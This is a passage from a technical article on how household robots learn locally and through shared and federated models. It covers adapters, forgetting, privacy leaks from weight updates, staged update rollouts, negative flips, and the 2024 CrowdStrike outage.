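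While the user is drinking from a cup, asking what they usually drink from it might score 2 × 2 = 4, and asking whether others may use it might score 1 × 2 = 2. Asking where the cup goes at night might score 0 × 2 = 0, so the program would hold that question until the user puts the cup away. If the user answers "I only use this cup for water", the program records the person, the cup, the drink and the word "only". If the user later corrects this, the program updates the record.

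Eighteen people tried this in a laboratory furnished as a home. Each tidied three sets of five objects, once deciding for themselves what to tell the robot, once answering questions afterwards and once answering questions as they worked. On a seven-point scale, they rated the burden of keeping track of what the robot still didn't know at 4.67 when they led the teaching, 2.87 with questions afterwards and 2.72 with questions during the task. They rated how much they had to reconstruct what they had been doing at 5.33 with questions afterwards and 3.56 with questions during the task. Overall workload hardly differed, and there was weak evidence that questions during the task interrupted people more. Eleven of the 18 liked being questioned during the task best.

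The experiment shows that people will tolerate a robot's questions for the length of a tidying session, but Hu and colleagues did not measure the accuracy of what the system stored, so it doesn't show that the robot learns the right things. Participants pretended that objects from a box were their own. A two-armed robot stood in the room, but it did not use the answers to find objects during the study.

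The learning did not run on the robot either. The glasses streamed video to a study server, and the language components used OpenAI's GPT-5. EgoAsk is therefore evidence about how to teach personal object knowledge, not about learning it locally. One participant asked for local processing, with nothing uploaded to a company's databases. A household could run the same kind of questioning on a smaller model at home, though the questions might be worse.

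### Adapters and retraining

A robot can use its memory to fetch the right kettle, but memory won't stop it from pouring clumsily. To change how a robot moves, engineers usually have to change the weights it uses, and training an adapter takes less compute than retraining the whole model.

A large model contains many tables of weights. Suppose one of them, *W*, has 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns, or about 4.2 million weights. A common kind of adapter leaves *W* fixed and adds the product of two much smaller tables:

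new table = *W* + *B* × *A*,

where *B* has 2,048 rows and 16 columns, and *A* has 16 rows and 2,048 columns. Together they hold 65,536 weights, about 1.6% of the number in *W*. Training changes only *B* and *A*. If the owner dislikes the result, the robot drops the product and has exactly the old table again.

Training an adapter takes much less memory than retraining the whole model. At two bytes per weight, a model with five billion weights takes up 10 gigabytes. A standard training method needs about 16 bytes for each weight it trains, because it also keeps track of the direction and size of recent changes. Retraining the whole model therefore takes about 80 gigabytes, whereas training an adapter with 1.6% as many weights adds little more than one gigabyte to the 10 that the fixed model takes up. An RTX 4090 graphics card has 24 gigabytes of memory, so it could in principle train the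 adapter but not the whole model. The finished adapter would take up about 160 megabytes, so a household could keep several.

Smaller models are easier to retrain. Huber and colleagues retrained the one that recognises people by their bodies and clothes. They labelled 808 detections of 19 people from Spot's front camera, used 605 for training and the rest for checking, and kept the model's early layers fixed. In a test with 20 people, the original model sorted the pictures into 63 individuals, while the retrained model sorted them into 19. The score for grouping pictures correctly rose from 0.36 to 0.83, where 1 is perfect.

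Much of this gain probably came from fitting the model to one robot's camera and surroundings, which is fine if the robot never works anywhere else. Collecting 808 labels would be harder in a home. A family of four might label a few dozen pictures of themselves, but is unlikely to label hundreds for every skill the robot needs to improve.

### How new learning erases old skills

Retraining can damage skills that nobody meant to change. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and a model with only two weights is enough to show it. Suppose the model predicts how hard to pull on an object:

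force = *a* × (1 if it has a handle) + *b* × (1 if it slides).

A drawer has a handle and slides, and it takes 10 newtons to open. The model predicts this correctly by adding *a* = 5 for the handle and *b* = 5 for the sliding. The household then buys a cooker whose lid has a handle, doesn't slide and needs 15 newtons. The model predicts 5, so the robot trains on the lid alone until *a* = 15. Training leaves *b* unchanged because *b* only affects predictions for objects that slide. The robot can now open the lid, but it pulls the drawer with 15 + 5 = 20 newtons, twice the right force.

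The model could have learned both skills. With *a* = 15 and *b* = −5, it would give 15 newtons for the lid and 10 for the drawer. Training didn't produce this solution because it included no drawers. Mixing old examples with the new ones would have prevented the mistake, and a provider can do that because it has the original training data. A robot in a home usually has only its own recordings, so it would need to keep examples of its older skills or receive some from the provider.

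An adapter makes forgetting reversible but doesn't prevent it. While an adapter trained on the cooker's lid is active, it may also change how the robot pulls drawers. The robot could switch the adapter on only for the cooker, but it would then have to recognise the cooker reliably. Entries in a memory largely avoid this problem, since an entry about the lid doesn't alter one about the drawer.

### Too few examples

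The scarcity of examples in a single home is a serious problem for learning physical skills but a minor one for learning personal facts. A robot can learn who owns a mug from one sentence, while a robot learning alone might wait years for a second example of an unfamiliar lid lock. More data also don't guarantee improvement. Collective Experience Learning reports that training made the small fleets' model worse.

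Instructions can fill part of the gap. The robot that loaded an air fryer did much better when a person talked it through the steps, and a household robot could store such steps as text after hearing them once. This works only if the robot's model can already turn "press the button, then lift" into suitable movements, which would require training on far more data than a home can supply. COOL and EgoAsk also began with recognition and language models that others had trained on large datasets. The evidence supports adding local learning to a capable model, but gives little reason to think that a robot could learn household work from scratch in one home.

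### Mistakes that stay in the home

A robot that learns from its household can also learn errors from it. In COOL, repeated use by one person counts as evidence of ownership. If a carer opens a resident's pill box every morning, the robot might conclude that the pills belong to the carer. The system can answer "shared" or "unknown", but if the resident never touches the box, the robot would only have evidence that the carer owns it.

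Unsafe habits are harder to catch when each robot learns on its own. Someone who always forces the pressure cooker open a little early, and has never been scalded, would teach the robot to do the same. In a shared system, recordings from more careful homes might outweigh the habit, or an engineer might notice it. But nobody outside the home sees what a robot learns alone, and the provider cannot easily test thousands of robots that have each learned something different.

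Hu and colleagues recommend letting users inspect, correct and delete what the robot has stored. One of their participants complained that the spoken reply "Okay, I've remembered it" did not reveal what the system had remembered. A resident who looked at the record would see that the pill box was misfiled. Inspection is less useful when the owner shares the robot's mistake. If a householder keeps drain cleaner in an old lemonade bottle and tells the robot that the bottle goes with the drinks, the record will look correct to the householder.

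Makers can guard against some of these dangers with limits that local learning cannot change, such as stopping the robot from turning a pressure cooker's lid while the pressure pin is up. But they can set such limits only for dangers that they foresee and that the robot can detect. A robot may, for example, mistake drain cleaner stored in a lemonade bottle for lemonade.

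## Shared models with local learning

A household robot can combine both designs, with the central system learning what many homes have in common and the robot learning the rest locally. One way is to run the shared model on every robot and add a private memory or adapter that stays in the home. Another is federated learning, in which each robot trains on its own data and sends the provider only the changes to the model's weights. Unlike a private memory or adapter, federated learning lets other households benefit from what one robot learns.

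### One mug in a shared model and a private layer

Suppose a girl asks the robot to put her mug away, and her brother's similar mug is next to it. The shared model can recognise and grip a mug, but it has no information about which one is hers. *Bring My Cup! Personalizing Vision-Language-Action Models with Visual Attentive Prompting* (2025) describes a way to find hers without any training. The robot keeps a few reference pictures of the girl's mug. A detector finds the mugs in view, and a program compares each of them with the pictures. The program highlights the best match in the camera image and rewrites the command to refer to it. The shared model then picks up the highlighted mug as it would any other.

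A map of objects and owners, like the one in COOL, could supply the rest by linking the mug to the girl and to the low shelf. The program would then add the shelf to the command. The shared model provides the category "mug" and the grip, while the owner and the shelf come from the private layer. If the provider improves the grip, this home gets the improvement without having sent in a picture of the mug. If the girl grows and wants a higher shelf, only one record has to change.

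The division between shared and local knowledge is less clear when a fact about handling applies in only one home. If a mug has a loose handle, for example, the robot should hold it by the body. A written note may be enough if the shared model can follow it. Otherwise, the robot needs an adapter.

### How an update can break the private layer

The private layer has to keep working when the provider replaces the shared model. A record such as "goes on the low shelf" doesn't depend on that model's weights, but an adapter does, because it was trained to correct one particular model.

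Suppose the shared model sets a grip force of 6 newtons for cups. A household has a thin porcelain cup that needs 4, so its robot trains an adapter that lowers the force by 2. The provider then updates the shared model to use 4 newtons for thin porcelain. The old adapter still subtracts 2, correcting a fault that the update has already fixed, so the robot grips the cup with only 2 newtons and drops it.

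Replacing the recognition model could also make some memories unusable. The new model would compute a different list of numbers for the same mug, and that list might not match the one COOL has stored. COOL keeps no pictures from which to recompute its lists, so its robot would have to look at every object again.

*Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) measured how replacing the underlying model damages adapters on language models small enough for phones. Each of 19 users had a personal adapter that predicted which of 15 tags the user would give a film. The study replaced the underlying model with a retrained version of the same structure and copied the adapters across. Accuracy fell by 7.2 percentage points, from 58.9%, and 18 of the 19 users were worse off. Of the answers that had been right, 23% were now wrong. The average fall understates these errors, called negative flips, because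 roughly 13 or 14 answers in every 100 went from right to wrong while about six went the other way. A household would probably notice the new mistakes before the improvements.

*ReLoRA* (2026) also found that old adapters did worse on an updated language model. If the new model has a different number of layers, the old adapter won't load. When Chen and colleagues used a published method to translate an adapter's weights to a model with a different structure, accuracy was 8.9%, compared with 26.3% with no adapter.

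### Repairing or avoiding broken adapters

Chen and colleagues compared several remedies on three upgrades that changed the model's structure. The table gives the range of results for film tagging.

| Remedy | User history the phone must keep | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Negative flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start again with the provider's general adapter | None | −15.4 to −12.1 | 38–47% |
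| Show the new model eight similar past examples | Inputs and the user's answers | −15.0 to −6.2 | 27–46% |
| Retrain the adapter | Inputs and the user's answers | +0.1 to +2.4 | 15–21% |
| Imitate the old model on the user's inputs | Inputs | −0.3 to +1.9 | 13–15% |
| Imitate the old model on public inputs | None | −1.9 to −0.5 | 13–14% |

Retraining works well, but the household has to keep its old training data for as long as it wants updates. For a robot, that could be years of kitchen video. If the provider hosts the adapters, it may not be allowed to hold that data at all. *Trans-LoRA* (Wang and Antognini, 2024) raises this problem for business customers.

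Heirloom avoids keeping the user's answers. Before the phone discards the old model, the program runs it on a set of inputs and saves the probability it gives each tag. The program then unloads the old model, loads the new one and trains a new adapter to give the same probabilities. For a model with four billion weights, this took 38 minutes on a phone and used 20% of the battery. A robot could do the same on its charging dock, but the experiment did not include movements, and a wrong grip is much more serious than a wrong film tag.

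Imitation also carries over the old model's mistakes. Chen and colleagues found that retraining corrected more of them than imitation did. If a robot has learned from its owner to force the pressure cooker's lid, imitation could pass the habit on to the new model, even if the provider released the update to stop robots doing that.

The household could instead keep the old shared model along with its adapter. The adapter keeps working, but the robot misses every later improvement to the shared model, including safety fixes. This makes sense for the few days it may take to repair an adapter, but much less as a permanent arrangement.

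Readable records avoid most of the problem. One record can hold a complete household fact, such as who owns the mug. The poor result for showing the model past examples is little evidence against records, because film tagging depends on a taste spread over many small choices, which eight examples may not convey. A robot should therefore store facts about the household as records and use adapters only for movements that it can't learn from a written instruction, so that fewer adapters need repair after each update.

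### When the two layers disagree

The robot also needs a rule for conflicts between the layers. A sensible rule is to use the private layer for facts specific to the home and the shared model for general facts, with safety facts overriding both. If the shared model places mugs in the wall cabinet and the household's record places the girl's mug on the low shelf, the robot should put her mug on the low shelf. But if her mug has a gilt rim and she wants milk microwaved in it, the robot should use another mug, because metal trim can spark.

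Safety facts should override preferences because a robot that ignores a hazard can injure someone, possibly a visitor who never expressed the preference. Ignoring a preference annoys someone, who can then correct the robot.

A household's own experience is also poor evidence about rare accidents. Suppose that opening a pressure cooker early scalds someone once in 10,000 times. A household that does this every day for five years, or about 1,825 times, has an 83% chance of never seeing an accident, so its robot can learn very little about the risk from the absence of accidents. Across 100,000 such homes, there would be about ten accidents a day.

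Safety facts can also come from the household. If a child is allergic to nuts, the household's record of the allergy should override any recipe in the shared model that contains them.

The provider could misuse this rule, for example by declaring a competitor's detergent unsafe. It should therefore have to name the injury or damage that each safety fact prevents, so that the household can dispute it. The rule is also hard to apply to adapters, because a habit stored in weights isn't a statement that a program can compare with a safety fact. For such habits, the robot needs fixed limits on its movements, as with the lid of a cooker under pressure.

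### Averaging what homes have learned

A robot's private layer doesn't help the next household that buys the cooker with the unusual lid lock. Federated learning is meant to help that household without collecting anyone's recordings. In each round, the server sends the current weights to the robots, and each robot trains them for a while on its own data. The robots return the changes and the number of examples they used. The server then averages the changes and starts the next round.

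The usual method gives each home influence in proportion to its examples. If home *k* has *n*ₖ examples and its training gives a weight the value *w*ₖ, then

new *w* = (*n*₁*w*₁ + *n*₂*w*₂ + … + *n*ₖ*w*ₖ) ÷ (*n*₁ + *n*₂ + … + *n*ₖ).

Suppose three homes have 100, 300 and 600 examples, and their training gives one weight the values 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5. The server computes

(100 × 0.2 + 300 × 0.4 + 600 × 0.5) ÷ 1,000 = (20 + 120 + 300) ÷ 1,000 = 0.44.

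It does the same for every other weight it averages.

Suppose this one number sets how hard the robots grip a glass, as a share of their full force. The home with 600 examples uses sturdy tumblers and gets 0.44 instead of 0.5, which may be good enough. The home with 100 examples has thin wine glasses, and its robot grips them with more than twice the force needed. More rounds won't fix this, because each home's data will keep moving the number towards its own value, and the server will keep combining the results into about the same number.

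A real model could learn to grip tumblers and wine glasses differently because it can distinguish them visually, but averaging can damage this ability too. *ForgeVLA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) simulated ten clients (separate learners, equivalent to homes here) and a set of ten tasks. With plain averaging, the model succeeded in 93.2% of attempts when every client had examples of all ten tasks. The rate fell to 75.6% with five tasks per client, 17.6% with three and 0.8% with one. Clients with fewer tasks may also have had less data, which could explain some of the drop. But *ForgeVLA* also reports that averaging made the model's internal representations of different tasks less distinct, so the model could no longer tell the tasks apart well.

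Pal, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *FedDRMan*, give a mathematical reason why averaging serves unusual homes poorly. They split each robot's change into a part that all the robots share and a part specific to that robot. Averaging preserves the shared part in full. But if 100 homes have equal influence and their specific parts point in unrelated directions, the combined specific part is at most a tenth as large as the largest single one. The server therefore groups robots whose changes are similar and keeps a separate model for each group, so homes with thin glasses might share one model and homes with tumblers another. In simulation, the full method reached a success rate of 80.7%, 11.6 percentage points above the best competing federated method.

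Adapters add a further error, because servers often average an adapter's two tables separately instead of averaging their product. If each table were a single number, a robot in one home might learn 1 × 3 and a robot in another 3 × 1. Both corrections equal 3, but averaging the tables separately gives 2 × 2, a correction of 4. *Co-VLA* (Li, Er and colleagues, 2026) reduces this error by penalising each client during training for moving its tables away from the shared ones.

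### FedVLA and its successors

Miao, Chang and colleagues (2025) presented *FedVLA* at the computer vision conference ICCV and describe it as the first federated training method for vision-language-action models. A scene parser sorts what the camera sees into objects named in the instruction, other nearby objects and background. The model contains several small networks, or experts, and uses only those that suit each piece of the input, about 1.2 per piece on average. The server gives more influence to clients whose experts were active in similar patterns. It averages only the middle of the model, and each client keeps its own input and output parts.

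Miao and colleagues tested FedVLA on four simulated tasks, such as closing a drawer, and four tasks with a real arm: wiping a plate, throwing away crumpled paper, opening a drawer and sorting pill bottles. Each client had one task, which implies four clients in each test, though they don't state the number. In simulation, FedVLA succeeded in 63.3% of trials, compared with 65.0% for central training and 51.7% for plain averaging. The training ran on one workstation, so the clients were not separate robots in separate places.

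Zhou and colleagues couldn't get FedVLA's official code, so they used a version written by others. It succeeded in no more than 2.2% of attempts on any of their four test sets. Its model was also about a fiftieth the size of theirs, so this isn't a fair replication, but the low success rate is still a reason not to rely heavily on FedVLA's original figures.

In *An Empirical Study and Open Testbed for Federated Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language-Action Models*, Duan, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested conditions closer to those of separate homes. They collected cube-stacking demonstrations at two and then three physical sites, each with its own arm, and compared plain averaging with central training. The table lists their results alongside the others.

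| Experiment | Clients | Authors' federated method | Plain averaging | Central training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miao and colleagues, real arm | 4 (implied) | 63.3% | 53.3% | 63.4% |
| Zhou and colleagues, simulation, hardest test set | 10 | 55.2% | 28.8% | 75.8% |
| Li and colleagues, real arm | 4 | 99.4% | 88.8% | 96.9% |
| Duan and colleagues, arms at two sites | 2 | – | 55.0% | 70.8% |
| Duan and colleagues, arms at three sites | 3 | – | 43.3% | 67.8% |

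Li and colleagues' method outperformed central training, but its four clients together processed four times as many examples per training step. The objects in the test were also only one or two centimetres from their positions in the demonstrations.

The results from separate sites are the most relevant to households, and the least encouraging. In simulation, Duan and colleagues found that the same model did as well with plain averaging (97.5%) as with central training (97.0%). With real arms, the averaged model did much worse than the centrally trained one. The arms were all of one type, but their calibration differed so much that the recorded positions of one wrist joint were about 102 degrees apart at two of the sites. The averaged model usually moved the arm to the right cube and then failed to grasp it firmly or stack it precisely. A manufacturer could avoid much of this by calibrating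 every robot in the factory, though wear would bring back some of the differences.

Averaging did have one advantage in simulation. When the researchers swapped the positions of objects, the averaged model succeeded in 43.3% of attempts, compared with 22.5% for the centrally trained one. They suggest that averaging cancels out positions that individual clients have memorised. This would be useful in homes, where people seldom put things back in exactly the same place.

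None of these experiments took place in people's homes. *Communication-Efficient Module-Wise Federated Learning for Grasp Pose Detection in Cluttered Environments* (2025) is probably the closest in subject matter. It used household and workshop objects, but with a single arm in a test set-up.

A provider could also combine federated learning with a private layer by averaging one part of the model across homes and keeping the rest local. Duan and colleagues found that this raised a small model's success rate from 75.3% to 85.8% but did not help two larger ones. It also left no usable model on the server, because the shared part had only trained alongside the clients' private parts and scored 0% without them. A new robot would therefore need a complete model from another source.

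### The cost of each round

Sending changes to the weights doesn't necessarily take less data than sending video. For π0.5, a model from Physical Intelligence, Duan and colleagues put the load at 7.24 gigabytes per round. Uploading that much takes 48 minutes on a home line that uploads 20 megabits per second. Over 100 rounds, the total is 724 gigabytes, about as much as 460 of the phone-packing recordings in *Learning from Fleet Experience*.

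With adapters, the load fell to 0.24 gigabytes, which takes about a minute and a half to upload and is practical for a home. The model still reached the same success rate by round 100. Success rates fell more for smaller models, however, from 75.3% to 55.3% for the smallest. NVIDIA reports an even larger reduction in load, from 28.6 to 0.094 gigabytes per client per round, for a model that answers questions about images and generates them. That test used eight simulated clients and no robots.

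### What changes to the weights reveal

Keeping the recordings at home doesn't guarantee that their contents stay there. A very simple model might multiply the brightness of each pixel by a weight and add up the results. When it trains on one picture, each weight changes by its pixel's brightness times a factor that is the same for the whole picture. The list of changes is therefore a lighter or darker copy of the picture, and anyone who receives the list can see what the picture shows.

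Larger models and larger batches of pictures mix this information up, but an attacker can still search for pictures that would have produced the same changes. Using adapters makes the search harder because the robot sends less data. Badiya, Manna and colleagues (2026) found in *Breaking the Privacy Promise* that adapters do not by themselves prevent the leak. The number of training examples can also reveal private information. For an adapter trained on pill boxes, it may show how often someone in the home takes medicine.

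Zhou and colleagues point to two protections that providers can add. In secure aggregation, the robots disguise their changes so that the server can read only the total. If two homes have changes of 0.2 and 0.4 and agree on a random number, say 7, one adds it and sends 7.2, and the other subtracts it and sends −6.6. The server adds them and gets 0.6 without learning either value. But the provider then can't inspect one home's changes for signs of poisoning. With differential privacy, the program limits how much any one example can affect the result and adds random noise. More noise protects the household better but makes the model worse. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method, which uses neither, gives no formal guarantee of privacy.

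Even with both protections, the system still has a central server. In NVIDIA's federated learning software, the server schedules the rounds and combines the changes. The provider also chooses the starting model and decides when to send out the result, so a bad average can reach every robot just as a bad centrally trained model can. If the server is down, the robots can keep working and training, but they stop learning from one another. Li and colleagues' method also needs every client to report in every round, which is hard to guarantee with household robots because people switch them off when they go on holiday.

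## How fast an update should reach every robot

A provider has to decide how quickly to send each new version of its shared model to the fleet, because a fast release spreads faults as quickly as corrections. Suppose an update teaches the robots to open the pressure cooker with the unusual lid lock. Until they receive it, robots in some homes will keep forcing the lid. But if the same update also makes them grip wine glasses too hard, sending it to every robot at once will break glasses in thousands of homes.

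The training loop in *SOP* is close to the fast extreme. The central server publishes new weights every 25 training steps, in a file of about 780 megabytes, and all ten robots fetch them almost at once, with no robot trying them first. That is workable with operators standing by. Homes have no operators, which is the main reason for a staged release, where the provider sends the update to a few robots first and to more only if those show no fault. Most homes then wait longer for the correction.

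### From new weights to the whole fleet

Training on the lid lock produces a file of weights. A careful provider gives the file a version number and tests it offline by running the old and new models on the same stored recordings and comparing their outputs case by case. These tests take little effort and can cover objects that no test kitchen has. But if the new model turns the lid further than the old one did, the recordings don't show what happens next. A simulator can compute that and repeat the attempt with a thousand different lids, although it may get the friction or the steam pressure wrong.

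The tests also need to cover tasks that the update wasn't meant to change. *Alignment Drives Reuse* (2026) gives an example from a system that revises its own robot-control code. A saved program for setting up a mug at a coffee machine worked with the revised code only when the researchers bypassed one stopping check. A higher score on the selected tests did not guarantee that older programs would still work. The system's instructions require it to test earlier successes that a change may affect, as well as the failures it is trying to fix.

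After the simulator come real robots, first the provider's own and then some in the homes of employees or volunteers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment*, tested a trial of this kind on a single system. Their robot tries each newly trained model for a limited number of attempts, and falls back on the old model or on scripted movements if the new one fails. To adopt the new model, it requires that

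success rate during the trial ≥ recent success rate with the old model − a set tolerance.

It applies a similar test to each skill that an earlier update added. A language model also reviews individual attempts, because the fallback can complete a task that the new model failed. The robot can return to the old model before the trial ends, but it can adopt the new one only at the end.

On ten simulated tasks, the robot succeeded in 73.8% of test attempts with these checks. When it retrained every 30 attempts and installed each result unchecked, it succeeded in 65.8%, barely more than the 64.8% with no retraining. Some of the difference may come from timing, since the checked system also chose when to train. On three tasks with a real robot, the success rate was 50.0% with checked updates and 38.3% without updates.

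Once an update has passed its trials, the other robots can download it while they charge. A 10-gigabyte model takes about 13 minutes to download over a home connection at 100 megabits per second. The robot writes the file to a second storage slot and keeps working from the first. It checks that the file is complete and carries the provider's signature, then waits until it is on its dock with nothing in its grippers. It restarts from the second slot and tests itself by moving its joints and identifying a few known objects. If it can't finish this test, a small start-up program restarts it from the first slot.

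The old weights stay in the first slot, so a later rollback takes minutes, though it can't undo physical harm such as a broken glass or a scalded hand. The robot also has to restore whatever it changed to suit the new model, such as a repaired adapter or a map in a new format, so it should keep the old copies. While Zhang and colleagues' robot tries a new model, it may record advice that the model fails at certain grasps. After a rollback, that advice would discourage the robot from using the old model for those grasps, even though the old model may be good at them. Their system therefore marks such advice as unverified whenever it adopts or rejects a model, and the robot can test the advice again.

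A robot that uses the shared model on the provider's servers doesn't need a second slot. The provider can still stage the release by sending only a few homes' requests to the new version at first.

### Robots that miss an update

Some robots are always switched off or disconnected when an update comes out. Suppose a provider releases a new version to 100,000 robots every week, and 90% of them install it within the week. At the end of a week, about 90,000 robots run the latest version, 9,000 run the one before, 900 are two versions behind and about 100 are further behind. A staged release adds to the mix of versions because the provider deliberately keeps most of the fleet on the old one.

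The provider has to support several versions at once and test updates from every version still in use, since a robot switched off during a long holiday skips the releases in between. Each recording a robot sends needs a version number. Without one, engineers may spend days looking for a fault that only an old version has, or credit the new version with the old one's successes. Two robots in the same house may also handle the same cooker differently, and the owner can't tell why unless each robot shows which version it runs.

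Being offline can protect a robot from a bad update, but a robot that loses its connection after installing one won't receive the order to roll back. Another robot may download an update on Monday and be switched off on Tuesday when the provider withdraws that update, so it misses the notice. Before switching to a new version, a robot should therefore check that the version is still approved, and keep the old one if it can't confirm this.

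### When a better model makes new mistakes

Higher accuracy alone is not enough reason to approve an update, because a more accurate shared model can still misidentify objects that the old one identified correctly. These errors, called negative flips, can also occur when a household's adapter is updated.

Suppose 100,000 robots each make 200 judgments a day about what an object is, for a total of 20 million. An update raises accuracy from 95% to 96%, but 1% of all judgments are negative flips, meaning that the old version got them right and the new one gets them wrong.

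| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model right** | 18,800,000 | 200,000 |
| **Old model wrong** | 400,000 | 600,000 |

The update reduces the robots' total mistakes from 1,000,000 a day to 800,000. It corrects 400,000 mistakes but adds 200,000 on things the robots used to get right. The average robot makes eight mistakes a day instead of ten, and two of the eight are new.

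Negative flips can occur even when the model's design and training data stay the same. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) compared two image-recognition networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Both were right 78.3% of the time, but they differed on 10.4% of the test pictures. If those differences split evenly, replacing one network with the other would cause negative flips on 5.2% of the pictures without improving accuracy.

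Real updates to language models have the same problem. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied five updates that raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 percentage points. One new model answered that the loudest animal on Earth is the howler monkey, though its predecessor had correctly named the blue whale. On a set of programming problems, the old models had solved between 43 and 125, and each new model failed 10 to 17 of those its predecessor had solved.

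Negative flips harm owners more than the average suggests because people adapt to a robot's faults. A family that knows its robot drops the glass oven dish will put the dish away themselves. They don't take that precaution with the kettle, which the robot has handled well for a year. The new mistakes are also spread unevenly across households. A robot that misjudges the kettle today will probably misjudge it tomorrow, so one household gets the same new mistake every morning while its neighbours notice only improvements.

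Negative flips also undermine a safety case, the documented argument that a robot is safe enough for a particular use. Suppose it relies on a test in which the old model recognised drain cleaner in all 3,000 pictures. If 1% of those answers flip, the new model misses the drain cleaner in 30 pictures, even though its average accuracy over all objects has improved. Average accuracy gives each of these mistakes the same weight as mistaking a sock for a glove. The provider therefore has to repeat the test for every version and report the results for dangerous objects separately.

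*Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, a 2024 paper, describes another kind of loss, in which the new model still classifies a picture correctly but is less robust than the old one to small changes in it. A provider that tests only the original 3,000 pictures would miss this.

### Training methods that reduce negative flips

Yan and colleagues proposed a method called focal distillation. During training, the program penalises the new model for departing from the old model's output. It multiplies the penalty on each example by

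α + β × (1 if the old model was right, 0 if it was wrong).

A positive β trains the new model to copy the old one's correct answers more strongly than its mistakes. Yan and colleagues also tried ensembles, which average the outputs of several networks. Ensembles produced fewer negative flips, but the new version had 187 million weights instead of 12 million, so it would need far more computing on the robot.

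Teaching a model new kinds of object makes negative flips more likely. Once the model has a category for pressure cookers, it can mistake a stockpot for one. In *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025) add a fixed bonus to the scores of all new categories during training and remove it afterwards. To recognise an old category despite the bonus, the model has to learn to score it above the new ones by a wider margin. This alone would leave the model weak on the new categories, so it also learns from the old model and from one trained normally on all the categories.

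The table compares each method with an ordinary update. ImageNet and CIFAR100 are standard collections of labelled pictures.

| Update | Method | Negative flips | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same network trained again, ImageNet | Focal distillation | 6.44% → 2.35% | 30.29% → 30.47% |
| Same network trained again, ImageNet | Ensembles | 6.44% → 1.70% | 30.29% → 25.98% |
| From 500 to 1,000 categories, ImageNet | Ricci and colleagues | 9.15% → 6.02% | 32.88% → 34.12% |
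| The same, with a larger new network | Ricci and colleagues | 6.14% → 3.49% | 26.38% → 25.50% |
| From 50 to 100 categories, CIFAR100 | Ricci and colleagues | 7.08% → 3.26% | 19.60% → 19.51% |

The ordinary update to 1,000 categories raised the model's error rate on the original 500 from 25.55% to 28.40%. In that test, the version of Ricci and colleagues' method with the fewest negative flips also raised the overall error rate. Another version avoided that increase, with 6.09% negative flips and a 32.76% error rate. The method requires training an extra model, and the provider has to find the right bonus by trial and error. All these experiments tested how well models name objects in pictures, so they don't show how well the methods would prevent new mistakes when robots handle objects.

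A robot could also keep the old model and use it in doubtful cases. Sheng and Lu tried this with language models by sending the riskiest-looking 10% of requests back to the old model. Only one of three cases showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points, or about three programming problems out of 164. The old model corrects some of the new model's mistakes but also makes mistakes that the new one would have avoided. Sheng and Lu found no warning sign that worked best for every task and every update.

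### What a small trial can find

Because some new mistakes will get through training and testing, a staged release has to find them in use. Suppose an update injures someone once in 10,000 robot-days, where a robot-day is one robot working for one day. The chance that *n* robot-days pass without an injury is

(1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*n*/10,000).

If an update causes an average of one injury per 10,000 robot-days, the provider needs to test it for about 30,000 robot-days (10,000 × ln 20) to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one injury. That could be 1,000 robots for 30 days. If the provider sends the update to 100,000 robots at once, it should expect about ten injuries on the first day.

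A week-long trial with 100 robots covers only 700 robot-days and has a 7% chance of showing an injury. In the other 93% of cases, the provider sees no injury and may conclude that the update is safe. The provider can do better by enlarging the trial in steps.

| Robots with the update | Days at this stage | Robot-days so far | Chance of at least one injury so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 | 700 | 7% |
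| 1,000 | 14 | 14,700 | 77% |
| 10,000 | 3 | 44,700 | 99% |

This schedule takes 24 days. If the provider stops the release at the first injury, the update usually injures one person, plus anyone else hurt before the report arrives.

Robots and days aren't fully interchangeable, though. Ten thousand robots working for three days add up to as many robot-days as 1,000 working for 30, but three days are too short to show that a new way of closing cupboards loosens the hinges after two weeks. A longer trial in the same homes is no more likely to include rare objects. If the update is dangerous only with a cooker that one home in 5,000 owns, a trial in 1,000 randomly chosen homes has an 18% chance of including one. The provider should therefore choose a varied set of homes for the trial.

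The calculation also assumes that the old version never causes this injury. If the old version causes it once in 20,000 robot-days and the new one once in 10,000, a single injury is weak evidence that the new version is worse. By a standard approximation, the provider needs more than 300,000 robot-days to have a 95% chance of detecting the doubling with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Only the full fleet could accumulate that many within a few days. The provider should therefore keep counting injuries after the last stage, and could leave some robots on the old version for comparison.

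### The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike skipped these stages when it updated the software that watches for attacks on its customers' computers. The update, a small file, crashed Windows machines.

According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the file contained patterns for recognising a type of attack. The definition these patterns relied on listed 21 input fields, but the program on customers' machines supplied only 20. Earlier files had a wildcard in the 21st field, which matches any value, so the program never tried to read the missing one. One of the new patterns required a specific value there, so the program tried to read past the end of its list of inputs. Because the program ran in the core of the operating system, this error crashed Windows.

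Several checks had missed the mismatch. CrowdStrike's automated tests also used a wildcard in the 21st field, and the program that validated new files assumed that the machines would supply 21 values. According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), the company trusted the new file partly because a stress test in March and four releases in March and April had gone well.

CrowdStrike released its main software in stages, using each version internally before sending it to early adopters. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. But none of this applied to the pattern files, which the company classed as configuration data and sent out quickly to keep up with attackers. A robot provider could easily make the same distinction, testing new weights for weeks but sending object entries or handling rules to every robot within minutes.

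The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Windows machines that were offline throughout that time were unaffected, but many that had crashed couldn't stay running long enough to download the corrected file, and people had to repair them by hand. By 29 July, ten days later, the number of Windows machines online was back to about 99% of its usual level. A second storage slot and an independent start-up program would help a robot recover from a crash like this by letting it return to its old version without a connection.

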